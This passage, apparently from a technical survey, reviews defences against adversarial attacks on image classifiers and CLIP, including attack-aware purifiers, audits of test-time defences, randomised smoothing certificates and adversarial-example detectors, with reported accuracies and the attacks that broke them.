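Li and colleagues also used generated attacks in their purifier, ADBM, but they retrained the denoiser on them. In AAOpt, the learned information about attacks is stored in a separate network, so a defender could replace that network without changing the image model.

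The second network receives only the difference, not the picture. It can therefore learn that attacks tend to be fine patterns with many values at the limit, but not that fooling a classifier about a horse takes a different pattern from fooling it about a ship. In that respect it is cruder than the malware defence, where each imaginary attacker chose an attack for a particular file.

A purifier that models the attack can still lose accuracy if it searches for too long. *NAPPure* (2025) describes a purifier that fits parameters describing the perturbation as it searches. On traffic signs under patch attacks, which cover part of the picture, its accuracy was 72.26% after 200 steps, 74.22% after 500 and 60.74% after 1,000. According to the paper, accuracy probably fell because the longer search over-optimised those parameters.

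### TARO, which combines noise levels

Score-Opt and AAOpt clean the candidate at one noise level per step, so they face the same trade-off as DiffPure between keeping detail and removing the attack. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, clean the candidate at two or three levels and combine the results. With two levels, the target for each step is

$$u = u_{\text{coarse}} + \gamma\,(u_{\text{fine}} - u_{\text{coarse}}),$$

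where $u_{\text{coarse}}$ is the picture cleaned at the higher noise level and $u_{\text{fine}}$ the one cleaned at the lower level. If a pixel value is 100 in the coarse version and 110 in the fine one, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 gives 105 and a $\gamma$ of 1.4, the usual setting, gives 114. A $\gamma$ above 1 thus exaggerates the detail that the coarse version has lost. The search moves the candidate towards the target and repeats this 20 times. In the main tests, the defence ran the whole procedure with 20 different sets of random numbers.

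TARO was most accurate under $\ell_\infty$ PGD with $\gamma$ near 1.5, where its accuracy was 87.04%. Accuracy was 73.56% at a $\gamma$ of 0.5 and 55.79% at 3. Wesego and Rooshenas also tried a consistency term, which penalises disagreement between the noise levels. At a $\gamma$ of 1.5, the term barely changed accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but raised it from 69.33% to 89.05% under $\ell_2$ attacks.

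Five search steps for a batch of 128 small images take 1.38 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, 20 steps repeated 20 times would take about 0.9 seconds per image.

### Does the attack model help?

TARO can run with or without AAOpt's attack model, which makes it the most direct test available of that model. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the two-level version of TARO and for Wesego and Rooshenas's re-runs of the older methods. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5.

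| Attack | Score-Opt (no attack model) | TARO (no attack model) | AAOpt (attack model) | TARO (attack model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD, approximate gradient | 64.96% | 88.27% | 85.12% | 86.91% |
| $\ell_2$ PGD, approximate gradient | 79.09% | 69.21% | 86.40% | 88.19% |
| $\ell_\infty$ BPDA | 81.36% | 88.90% | 91.36% | 92.49% |
| $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack through the full search | 74.22% | 71.09% | 85.54% | 87.50% |

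In the first row, TARO does slightly better without an attack model, but the attacker used a gradient based on one step of the search, the same kind of shortcut as in the Score-Opt tests. The second row gives reason to doubt this result. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is normally the weaker threat, and Score-Opt did better under it, but TARO without an attack model did 19 points worse. When AutoAttack traced the gradient through all the steps, TARO's $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell to 71.09%, so the shortcut had missed many successful attacks.

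The last row is the best evidence for an attack model. The two methods that have one kept about 86%, and the two without kept about 73%. This test used only 128 pictures, so each figure could easily be off by three or four points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The two-point difference between AAOpt and TARO with an attack model is only two or three pictures, which is too small to be meaningful.

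The attack model itself may not have caused the gap. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, TARO reached 88.99% with the consistency term alone, slightly above the 88.19% it reached with an attack model, even though the consistency term contains no information about attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas did not run the full AutoAttack test on the version without an attack model. In the PGD tests, the version with the attack model also used a learning rate five times as high and drew its noise levels at random, while the other version followed a fixed schedule. Randomness alone can make a purifier harder to attack. Running the same search with $\lambda$ set to zero would separate these effects.

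The full AutoAttack test may also have been weaker than expected. It should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD with an approximate gradient, but Score-Opt scored nine points higher under it, and the two methods with attack models scored no lower. Gradients computed through many noisy steps may have been too erratic to be useful. If so, TARO's true robust accuracy could be well below 87.50%. That figure is about 12 points above the best adversarially trained networks and close to the 90% or so that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people.

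The BPDA figures are even less informative because the attack had almost no effect. With three noise levels and the attack model, TARO scored 93.59% on clean images and 93.04% under BPDA.

To save computation, each search step treats its target as fixed, which could hide gradient information from an attacker. Wesego and Rooshenas also tested the defence without this simplification, and robust accuracy fell by only one or two points. But they measured the change with the approximate-gradient attack, which had already missed a 17-point weakness.

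### When the attack is unfamiliar

A learned attack model could mislead the search when the real attack is of another kind. One test of this is the low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues, which makes smooth changes that a denoiser tends not to remove. It reduced a version of DiffPure to 0% accuracy, while AAOpt kept 85.41% and TARO with an attack model kept 90.10%. When the attacker computed the changes on DiffPure and then tried them on the other two defences, AAOpt kept 93.2% and TARO kept 94.7%.

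The direct test used 64 images in each of three trials. It did not include TARO without an attack model, so it can't show that the attack model made the difference. The 90.10% is also higher than TARO's score under AutoAttack, even though low-frequency changes can exceed 8/255 and one would expect them to do more harm, so the result needs to be re-tested.

In two other experiments, the attack model lowered TARO's accuracy. One used images with non-adversarial damage, such as snow, JPEG compression or random noise. TARO averaged 89.1% on these without the attack model and 87.4% with it, while the undefended classifier averaged 76.3%. The other used Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, attacked with $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255. TARO's accuracy was 72.3% without the attack model and 67.3% with it, but this test may have favoured the version without the attack model, as the approximate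 gradient did on CIFAR-10.

A more informative experiment would train the attack model on one kind of attack, test the defence against another, and compare the result with that of a defence without an attack model. Naveiro and colleagues did something similar for spam when they gave the defender wrong beliefs about the spammer. The image experiments don't show how wrong an attack model can be before the defence would work better without it.

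The results for AAOpt and TARO come from their inventors. Another team, Wesego and Rooshenas, re-ran Score-Opt and got about 65% under PGD, close to the 67.68% that its inventors reported. But the re-run used much the same approximate gradient, so it confirms the earlier measurement without testing Score-Opt against a stronger attack.

### Nine defences that adapt to each input

A 2022 audit by Croce and colleagues gives some idea of how this kind of defence usually performs when outsiders test it. They attacked nine defences that run an optimisation or similar iterative procedure on every input. Some of these defences change the image, and others change the classifier's internal state. In the table, "classifier alone" is the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, except the second row, which is for 2/255.

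| What the defence does to each input | Running time | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the features with a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the output of every layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raises the loss for all labels at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
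| Makes altered copies give the same output | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Makes the picture look clean to a second network | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Lowers a detector's suspicion | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Matches features of altered copies | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and follows a diffusion-style model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

(The 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original attack. The inventors had reported about 50%.)

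All nine defences were less robust than reported. Five of them used a classifier that was already robust; none of the five improved it, and four made it worse. The only large gain came from the defence in the last row, which is also the most similar to Score-Opt. It adds noise to the picture, takes ten steps towards more probable pictures, and averages the predictions from ten such runs. This raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%, less than half the reported figure and well below what adversarial training achieved at the time.

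The fourth defence changes the picture so that the classifier becomes more confident in whatever label it has already chosen. Apart from rare numerical errors, this can't turn a wrong label into a right one. But it flattens the loss, which weakens any attack that relies on gradients or on the classifier's probabilities. When Croce and colleagues used a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label, the classifier's accuracy was exactly the same with and without the defence.

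Several of the overestimates arose because the AutoAttack software returns the original picture when it fails to fool a network. Some inventors had attacked a robust classifier without the defence and then passed the results through the defence, so most of the "attacked" pictures in their tests were clean. Croce and colleagues instead kept the altered picture with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled the classifier. For the fifth defence, they averaged gradients over all the intermediate pictures in the cleaning process, so that the attack pushed each picture towards a wrong label. This reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

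The audit does not rule out that a later defence could work. Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra computation might even become an advantage if it slows the attacker more than the defender. But they recommend reporting any gain in robustness alongside the added running time. In 2022, most of these defences added little or no robustness while requiring between 2 and 518 times the computation.

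### Defences for CLIP

CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. To classify a picture, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a deer", and picks the closest. CLIP can therefore handle new classes without being trained on them, but small attacks fool it easily. The usual remedy is to fine-tune it on attacked pictures, which test-time defences try to avoid.

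*CLIPure* (2025) cleans an image's embedding instead of its pixels, using either a diffusion model or a measure of similarity within CLIP's embedding space. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, it reported 91.1% accuracy with the similarity measure and 88.0% with the diffusion model, compared with 71.7% for the best previous method. It also reported 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255. When Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a corrected gradient, the accuracy of both versions fell to 0.0%.

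As in MimicDiffusion's original tests, the attack had left out the gradient of a gradient. Each cleaning step moves the current point $z$ to $z - \eta\nabla L(z)$, where $L$ is the loss that the defence tries to lower and $\eta$ the step size. The attacker needs to know how a small change before the step affects the point after it, which is given by

$$I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L(z).$$

The faulty attack treats $\nabla L(z)$ as a constant, which removes the second term and leaves only $I$. It therefore has the same weakness as BPDA with the do-nothing stand-in. Suppose each cleaning step halves any change in one direction and leaves changes in another direction alone. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of a change in the first direction remains. A correct gradient leads the attacker to concentrate on the second direction, but the faulty one doesn't account for the difference. MimicDiffusion's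 original tests contained a similar error. Averaging over random draws doesn't correct the gradient, because the same term is missing in every draw.

A test-time counterattack changes the received picture itself. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses CLIP's own image encoder, without further training, to compute a perturbation that moves the picture's embedding away from its starting point. If an attack has put the embedding in the wrong place, almost any other place may be better. The counterattack risks spoiling a clean picture, which has no such error to correct. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends the method by using several views of the picture to guide the counterattack.

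The third defence in the 2022 audit uses a similar idea. It attacks the input image in the hope that wrong labels are easier to change than right ones, but it made a robust classifier two points worse. Counterattacks for CLIP have more room to help because CLIP alone has almost no robustness. However, they also run an optimisation on each input, and an attack that treats the counterattack as a constant would leave out the same term whose omission made CLIPure look robust.

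## Averaging over added noise, with a guarantee

A better attack may lower a purifier's measured accuracy. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter its answer. It makes many copies of the received picture, adds random noise to each, labels each with a classifier, and returns the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to train the first provably robust classifier for ImageNet. Soon afterwards, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the largest guarantee that the votes alone can support in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

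### What the vote proves

Let $f$ be the ordinary classifier and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\epsilon) = c\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ gives the same label to every picture within an $\ell_2$ distance of

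$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

$R$ is called the certified radius. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ because a normal variable has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Suppose 90% of a picture's noisy copies come out as "horse" and 10% as "deer". An attacker who changes the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, while the regions that $f$ labels "horse" and "deer" stay where they are. The worst case for the defender is that the deer region lies entirely in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to it. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ along any direction, so a flat boundary with 90% of the cloud in front of it must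 be $1.28\sigma$ from the centre. The attacker has to move the cloud that far before "deer" gets half the votes. In general, the share of "horse" after the attack is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each by only about 2.9/255. The usual $\ell_\infty$ test allows changes of length up to 1.74. To certify that radius with the same noise, "horse" would have to win all but about one in 4,000 votes.

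The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it works for networks of any size and design. It is also tight. Some classifier with the same vote shares changes its label just beyond $R$, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. A real network's boundary is rarely the worst case, so its smoothed version may well keep the same label beyond the certified radius.

### How many copies it takes

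Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. To certify a picture, Cohen and colleagues choose the label with 100 noisy copies, then use another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. They set $p_B$ to one minus that bound. In the horse example, 90% of the votes would certify a radius of about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and 0.63 with 100,000.

Larger radii need far more copies. The table applies their formula to the best possible case, in which every copy gets the same label.

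| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest provable radius | With $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | 0.95 |

Certifying one picture using 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

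Labelling a picture takes much less computation than certifying it. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. Their procedure returns a label only if it is clearly ahead, and otherwise abstains. If only two labels receive votes, the leading one needs at least 67 out of 100. On unattacked pictures, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

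The proof still applies to a system that only assigns labels. If the attacker's change is smaller than the smoothed classifier's radius around the original picture, the attacker may force an abstention, but each attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a different label. Much of the computation in published tests therefore goes into measuring the guarantee. An owner who wants to know whether a received picture is safe has to do that computation too.

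### A crude attack model that still gives a proof

Arce and colleagues show that randomised smoothing is a special case of the averaging identity, with three simplifications. The defender uses one fixed network, treats every possible arrangement of pixel values as an equally likely original, and models the attack as Gaussian noise, $p(x' \mid x) = \mathcal{N}(x';\, x, \sigma^2 I)$. Because $p(x)$ is constant, Bayes' rule gives

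$$p(x \mid x') \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This depends only on the distance between the two pictures. Read as a distribution over $x$, it is therefore a normal distribution centred on $x'$, and the averaging identity becomes

$$p(y \mid x') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(x',\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[p(y \mid x)\big].$$

So drawing possible originals amounts to adding noise to the received picture. The identity averages probabilities, whereas Cohen and colleagues count labels. Their guarantee covers both versions because their theorem allows $f$ to be random, so we can treat $p(y \mid x)$ as the probability that $f$ returns $y$.

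These assumptions are poor as beliefs, since they make a photograph of a horse no more likely than a screen of static and describe an attacker who changes pixels at random. In the malware defence, a wrong belief about the attacker could lead to the wrong decision. The certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't require the noise to resemble an attack. The defender adds the noise and so knows its distribution exactly, and the proof covers every shift of that distribution up to a given length, however the attacker chose it. Poor assumptions still reduce accuracy, because the network has to label pictures covered in static. Its votes spread across more labels, so the radius shrinks or the wrong label wins.

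DiffPure adds far too little noise for a useful certificate at 8/255. A perturbation of that size can shift the image by ten standard deviations of the noise, so certifying the correct label would require it to receive all but about one in $10^{23}$ votes.

### Removing the noise before the vote

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy copies because it saw none in training. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures, which means that the owner of an existing classifier can't simply add the defence. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which cleans each noisy copy before an unchanged classifier labels it. The theorem still applies, since the denoiser and classifier together count as $f$. The denoiser also brings in some knowledge of what normal pictures look like, which the flat $p(x)$ lacks. But with the denoisers that Salman and colleagues trained, certified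 accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. (Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that get the correct label with a certified radius at least that large.)

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser and reached 71.1%. They choose the diffusion step $t$ whose noise level matches the added noise, $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, scale the noisy picture by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and run the denoiser once to estimate the clean picture.

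A single denoising step gives a blurry picture that is usually faithful to the original. The standard many-step process gives a sharper one, but it adds fresh noise at each step and may introduce details from another class. Carlini and colleagues found that a multi-step sampler with no fresh noise did better than the single step. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, one classifier correctly labelled 73.0% of the pictures cleaned by this sampler, against 64.0% with a single step. However, the sampler ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy, which takes a lot of computation when a certificate needs thousands of copies.

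They also investigated why diffusion models make better denoisers than purpose-built ones. A model trained only on noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ gave 60.1% accuracy at that noise level, while the same kind of model trained on the usual wide range of noise levels gave 72.3%.

Part of the ImageNet gain came from the classifier, which was 88.6% accurate on clean pictures. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, repeated the method with a smaller classifier that was 81.35% accurate, and certified accuracy at 0.5 was 61.0%. That is only four points above 57%, the best result from before diffusion models.

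On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% of pictures at a radius of 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0, using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. For these figures, they also trained the classifier briefly on denoised pictures.

### Results from 2025

Lei and colleagues replaced the denoiser and classifier with one network. They trained it first to give similar internal representations to versions of the same picture with slightly different amounts of noise, and then to label noisy pictures directly. With 10,000 copies, it certified an ImageNet picture in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for their re-run of Carlini and colleagues' method. A variant that takes several denoising steps and a further vote for each copy took over 52 minutes. It did slightly better than the new network at a radius of 0.5 (64.6% against 62.6%) and worse at every larger radius they tested.

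Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion denoiser and adversarially trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. For each training picture, they used gradient steps to look for noise that leaves the denoised picture hard to classify.

The best noise level differs from picture to picture. More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more detail. The defender can't simply choose the best level for each received picture, because an attacker could alter the picture so that the defence chooses a different level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if the chosen noise level is constant throughout the certified region. To guarantee a constant level, the method also smooths the network that chooses it. The final radius is the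 smaller of the two networks' radii.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, larger network | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 100,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 10,000 |
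| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | 10,000 |

The 74% comes from only 100 images, so it could easily be off by four points or more, and its lead over the 71.1% may be due to chance. Hedayatnia and colleagues also report 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The result at 1.0 is about four points better than the best older method in their comparison.

In every row except the last, each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. The model that Carlini and colleagues used to certify 71.1% at 0.5 certifies nothing at 1.0. Sun and colleagues use one system for every radius, which makes their row look worse than it is. Even so, the gain from adapting the noise is small on ImageNet. In their own tests, the older method with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5 did better at every radius they tested up to 1.5 (for example,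 64.4% against 60.6% at 0.5). It did worse only at 2.0, where it can't certify anything. The adaptive version also takes 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 14.07.

### Replacing most of the votes

Another way to reduce the computation is to estimate the vote without running the network on every noisy copy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near each input and calculates the effect of the noise with a formula. It reports that this makes certification nearly ten times as fast and gives 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 3 (the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), versus 29.2% for the best older method in its comparison. The paper calls the certification statistically sound, but a certificate based on a linear approximation needs a bound on the approximation's error, whereas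 the original theorem assumes nothing about the network. An improvement this large should be checked against the real network's votes.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. Their rule approves a prediction if a score that takes little compute, such as the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy, is high enough. They use clean, unlabelled pictures to set the threshold so that, on average, the rule approves a label changed by an attack for at most 5% of future inputs.

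On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.06% of pictures. The faster rule approved 56.11% with 51 copies, 50 of them used to choose the label. When the defender ran the full certificate on every picture the rule rejected, the approved share rose to 72.35%, using an average of 829 copies per picture.

The 5% limit is an average over pictures drawn from the same source as the clean collection. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter may look for ones that the rule wrongly approves, and the guarantee does not limit how often that would work. Choosing the picture does not help against the ordinary certificate, which applies to each picture separately.

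### Small radii and slow sampling

Kassis and colleagues left certified defences out of their tests of diffusion purifiers. They object that the guarantees cover only small $\ell_2$ changes, that people may not notice changes well beyond the certified radius, and that certifying each input takes thousands of samples. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which itself proposes a smoothing method, acknowledges that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on normal inputs.

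The objection that the certified radii are too small is largely right. At a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover the CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the main comparison by Sun and colleagues is 8.83%, while the best adversarially trained networks have a measured accuracy of about 75%. ImageNet is harder still, because a budget of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel picture allows an $\ell_2$ change of about 6.1, twice the largest radius for which Carlini and colleagues report a result. The smooth, low-frequency changes that defeated DiffPure can also exceed these radii.

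But 8.83% is only the accuracy that Sun and colleagues could prove at 8/255. The smoothed classifier's real accuracy may be much higher, and measuring it would require attacks, which give uncertain results.

The slowness matters less, because a hundred noisy copies are enough to label most pictures, and the network by Lei and colleagues can certify a picture in seconds. Certification is still too slow for a busy service that needs a certificate for every input, but it is practical for occasional important decisions.

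At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the comparison is closer. Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5%, while the purifier TARO, with its attack model, scored 88.19% under PGD with an approximate gradient. The certified figure is better evidence because no attack within the radius can push the smoothed classifier's accuracy below it, apart from the small chance of error in counting votes. A stronger attack could reduce TARO's score to almost nothing, as happened to CLIPure. An owner who worries about small $\ell_2$ changes therefore has a good reason to prefer smoothing. At 8/255, the certificate guarantees too little to settle the choice between defences, which still depends on measured accuracy under attack.

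## Rejecting inputs that look attacked

To reject attacked inputs, a defender only needs a score that separates them from normal ones. This sounds easier than the other defences, because the defender doesn't have to recover the original input or find the right label for an attacked one. Researchers have proposed many such scores, often with impressive detection rates, but most failed against attackers who knew about the detector. These failures are less surprising given a short proof that shows how to turn a reliable detector into a robust classifier.

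### Density and disagreement

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that an attack pushes a picture off the low-dimensional surface near which normal pictures lie. Their detector combines two signs that this has happened.

1. Run the classifier on $x'$. Record the label $t$ and the features $\phi(x')$, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer.
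2. Compare these features with those of every training picture of class $t$ (the set $X_t$), to estimate how densely such pictures surround $x'$:
$$K(x') = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x')-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$
3. Run the classifier $T = 50$ more times with dropout, which switches off random units, and measure how much the predictions $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ vary:
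$$U(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert\hat{y}_i\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big\rVert^2.$$
4. Combine the two numbers into one score with a logistic regression, and reject $x'$ if the score exceeds a threshold.

In step 2, a training picture at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.37 to the sum, one at $2\sigma$ contributes 0.018, and one at $3\sigma$ contributes almost nothing. A horse picture that an attacker has changed just enough to be labelled "deer" may still be far from most real deer, which would make its density low. In step 3, $U$ is 0 if all 50 runs agree, and 0.5 if half are certain of "horse" and half of "deer".

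The dropout uncertainty and density scores each catch attacks that the other misses. One attack keeps altering the picture long after the label has changed, which moves it far into the wrong class's region. On CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of these altered pictures had a higher dropout uncertainty than their originals, but 98.8% had a lower density.

Feinman and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked picture gets a more suspicious score than a random unattacked one. Guessing gives 50%. The combined detector scored 92.59% on MNIST and 85.54% on CIFAR-10. The unattacked pictures included some with random noise of about the same size as the attacks, so the detector couldn't succeed by flagging every altered picture. The abstract describes the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm", but the logistic regression in step 4 learned from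 examples of all four attacks in the test.

### Distances, dimensions and batches

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the stored features with a summary. They treat the features $f(x)$ of each class as a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

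$$M(x') = \max_c\; -\big(f(x')-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x')-\mu_c\big).$$

The covariance matrix scales each deviation by how much the features normally vary. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 0.04 to the squared distance for the first and 16 for the second. For a layer with 512 features and ten classes, the defender stores about 267,000 numbers, compared with 25.6 million for storing the features of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

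The detector computes this score at several layers, and a logistic regression sets the weight of each. When Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on the same attack that they tested, the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 95.84% against the strongest of their four attacks and 91.57% against another, DeepFool. With weights fitted only on single-step attacks, these fell to 93.90% and 78.06%. (Their introduction presents the 95.8% as the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which would be a stronger result, but their results table lists it as an AUC.)

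Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how many directions a picture's neighbours spread out in. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours, while in ten dimensions it multiplies it by 1,024. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that an attack can use every dimension of the input, so the neighbourhood of an attacked picture should have more dimensions. They estimate the number from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest pictures in a small batch of clean training data:

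$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x') = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The estimate is about 1.4 if most neighbours are half as far away as the farthest one, and about 9.5 if they are 90% as far away. The detector calculates it at every layer and combines the results with a logistic regression. The CIFAR-10 tests used 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 pictures. The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 98.94% against an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, the strongest attack tested.

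A two-sample test examines a whole batch of inputs at once. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Grosse and others, uses the maximum mean discrepancy. Given a similarity measure $k$, a set $A$ of normal inputs and a set $B$ of received ones, this is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean} k(a,a') + \operatorname{mean} k(b,b') - 2\operatorname{mean} k(a,b).$$

"On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples" tests whether a batch of inputs contains attacked ones by comparing it with a set of clean inputs. The test computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets, which is near zero when inputs are as similar across the sets as they are within each set. To judge whether the value is unusually large, the defender pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and recomputes it for each split. For most of the data sets and models in the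 paper, 50 attacked inputs were enough for reliable detection. But the test can't identify which inputs in a batch are attacked, and it would struggle to detect a single attacked input.

| Detector | What it keeps from the training data | Tuned on known attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | Features of every training picture | Yes, to combine the two scores |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and a covariance matrix for each layer | Yes, to weight the layers |
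| Local dimensionality | Clean pictures to compare with each input | Yes, to weight the layers |
| Two-sample test | A set of normal inputs | No |

### Ten detectors, three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows its design but not its parameters, and one who knows everything. Instead of fixing a budget, they measured the average $\ell_2$ change needed to produce a chosen wrong label $t$ without being rejected. Their basic attack minimises

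$$\lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\!\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(\tilde{x})_i - Z(\tilde{x})_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z$ gives the classifier's scores before softmax and $c$ balances the two terms. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the wrong label must be. At $\kappa = 0$ it barely wins, and larger values give high-confidence adversarial examples.

To attack a detector that is itself a neural network, an attacker can treat rejection as an extra class with the score $(Z_D + 1)\max_i Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $Z_D$ is positive when the detector rejects. If the classifier's top score is 10, the extra class scores 12 and wins when $Z_D$ is 0.2, but scores 8 and loses when $Z_D$ is −0.2. Any image that this combined network assigns to the target class $t$ also passes the detector, so the attacker can use the ordinary attack on the combined network.

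| What the detector does | Attacker unaware of it | Average change needed by a fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "attacked" class to the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | 2.26 on MNIST, up from 2.05 |
| Runs a second network on the picture | Catches 98% on MNIST | 2.31 on MNIST, up from 2.05 |
| Runs a second network on hidden layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | 0.227 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.169 |
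| Checks the picture's minor principal components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Can be evaded by leaving those components alone |
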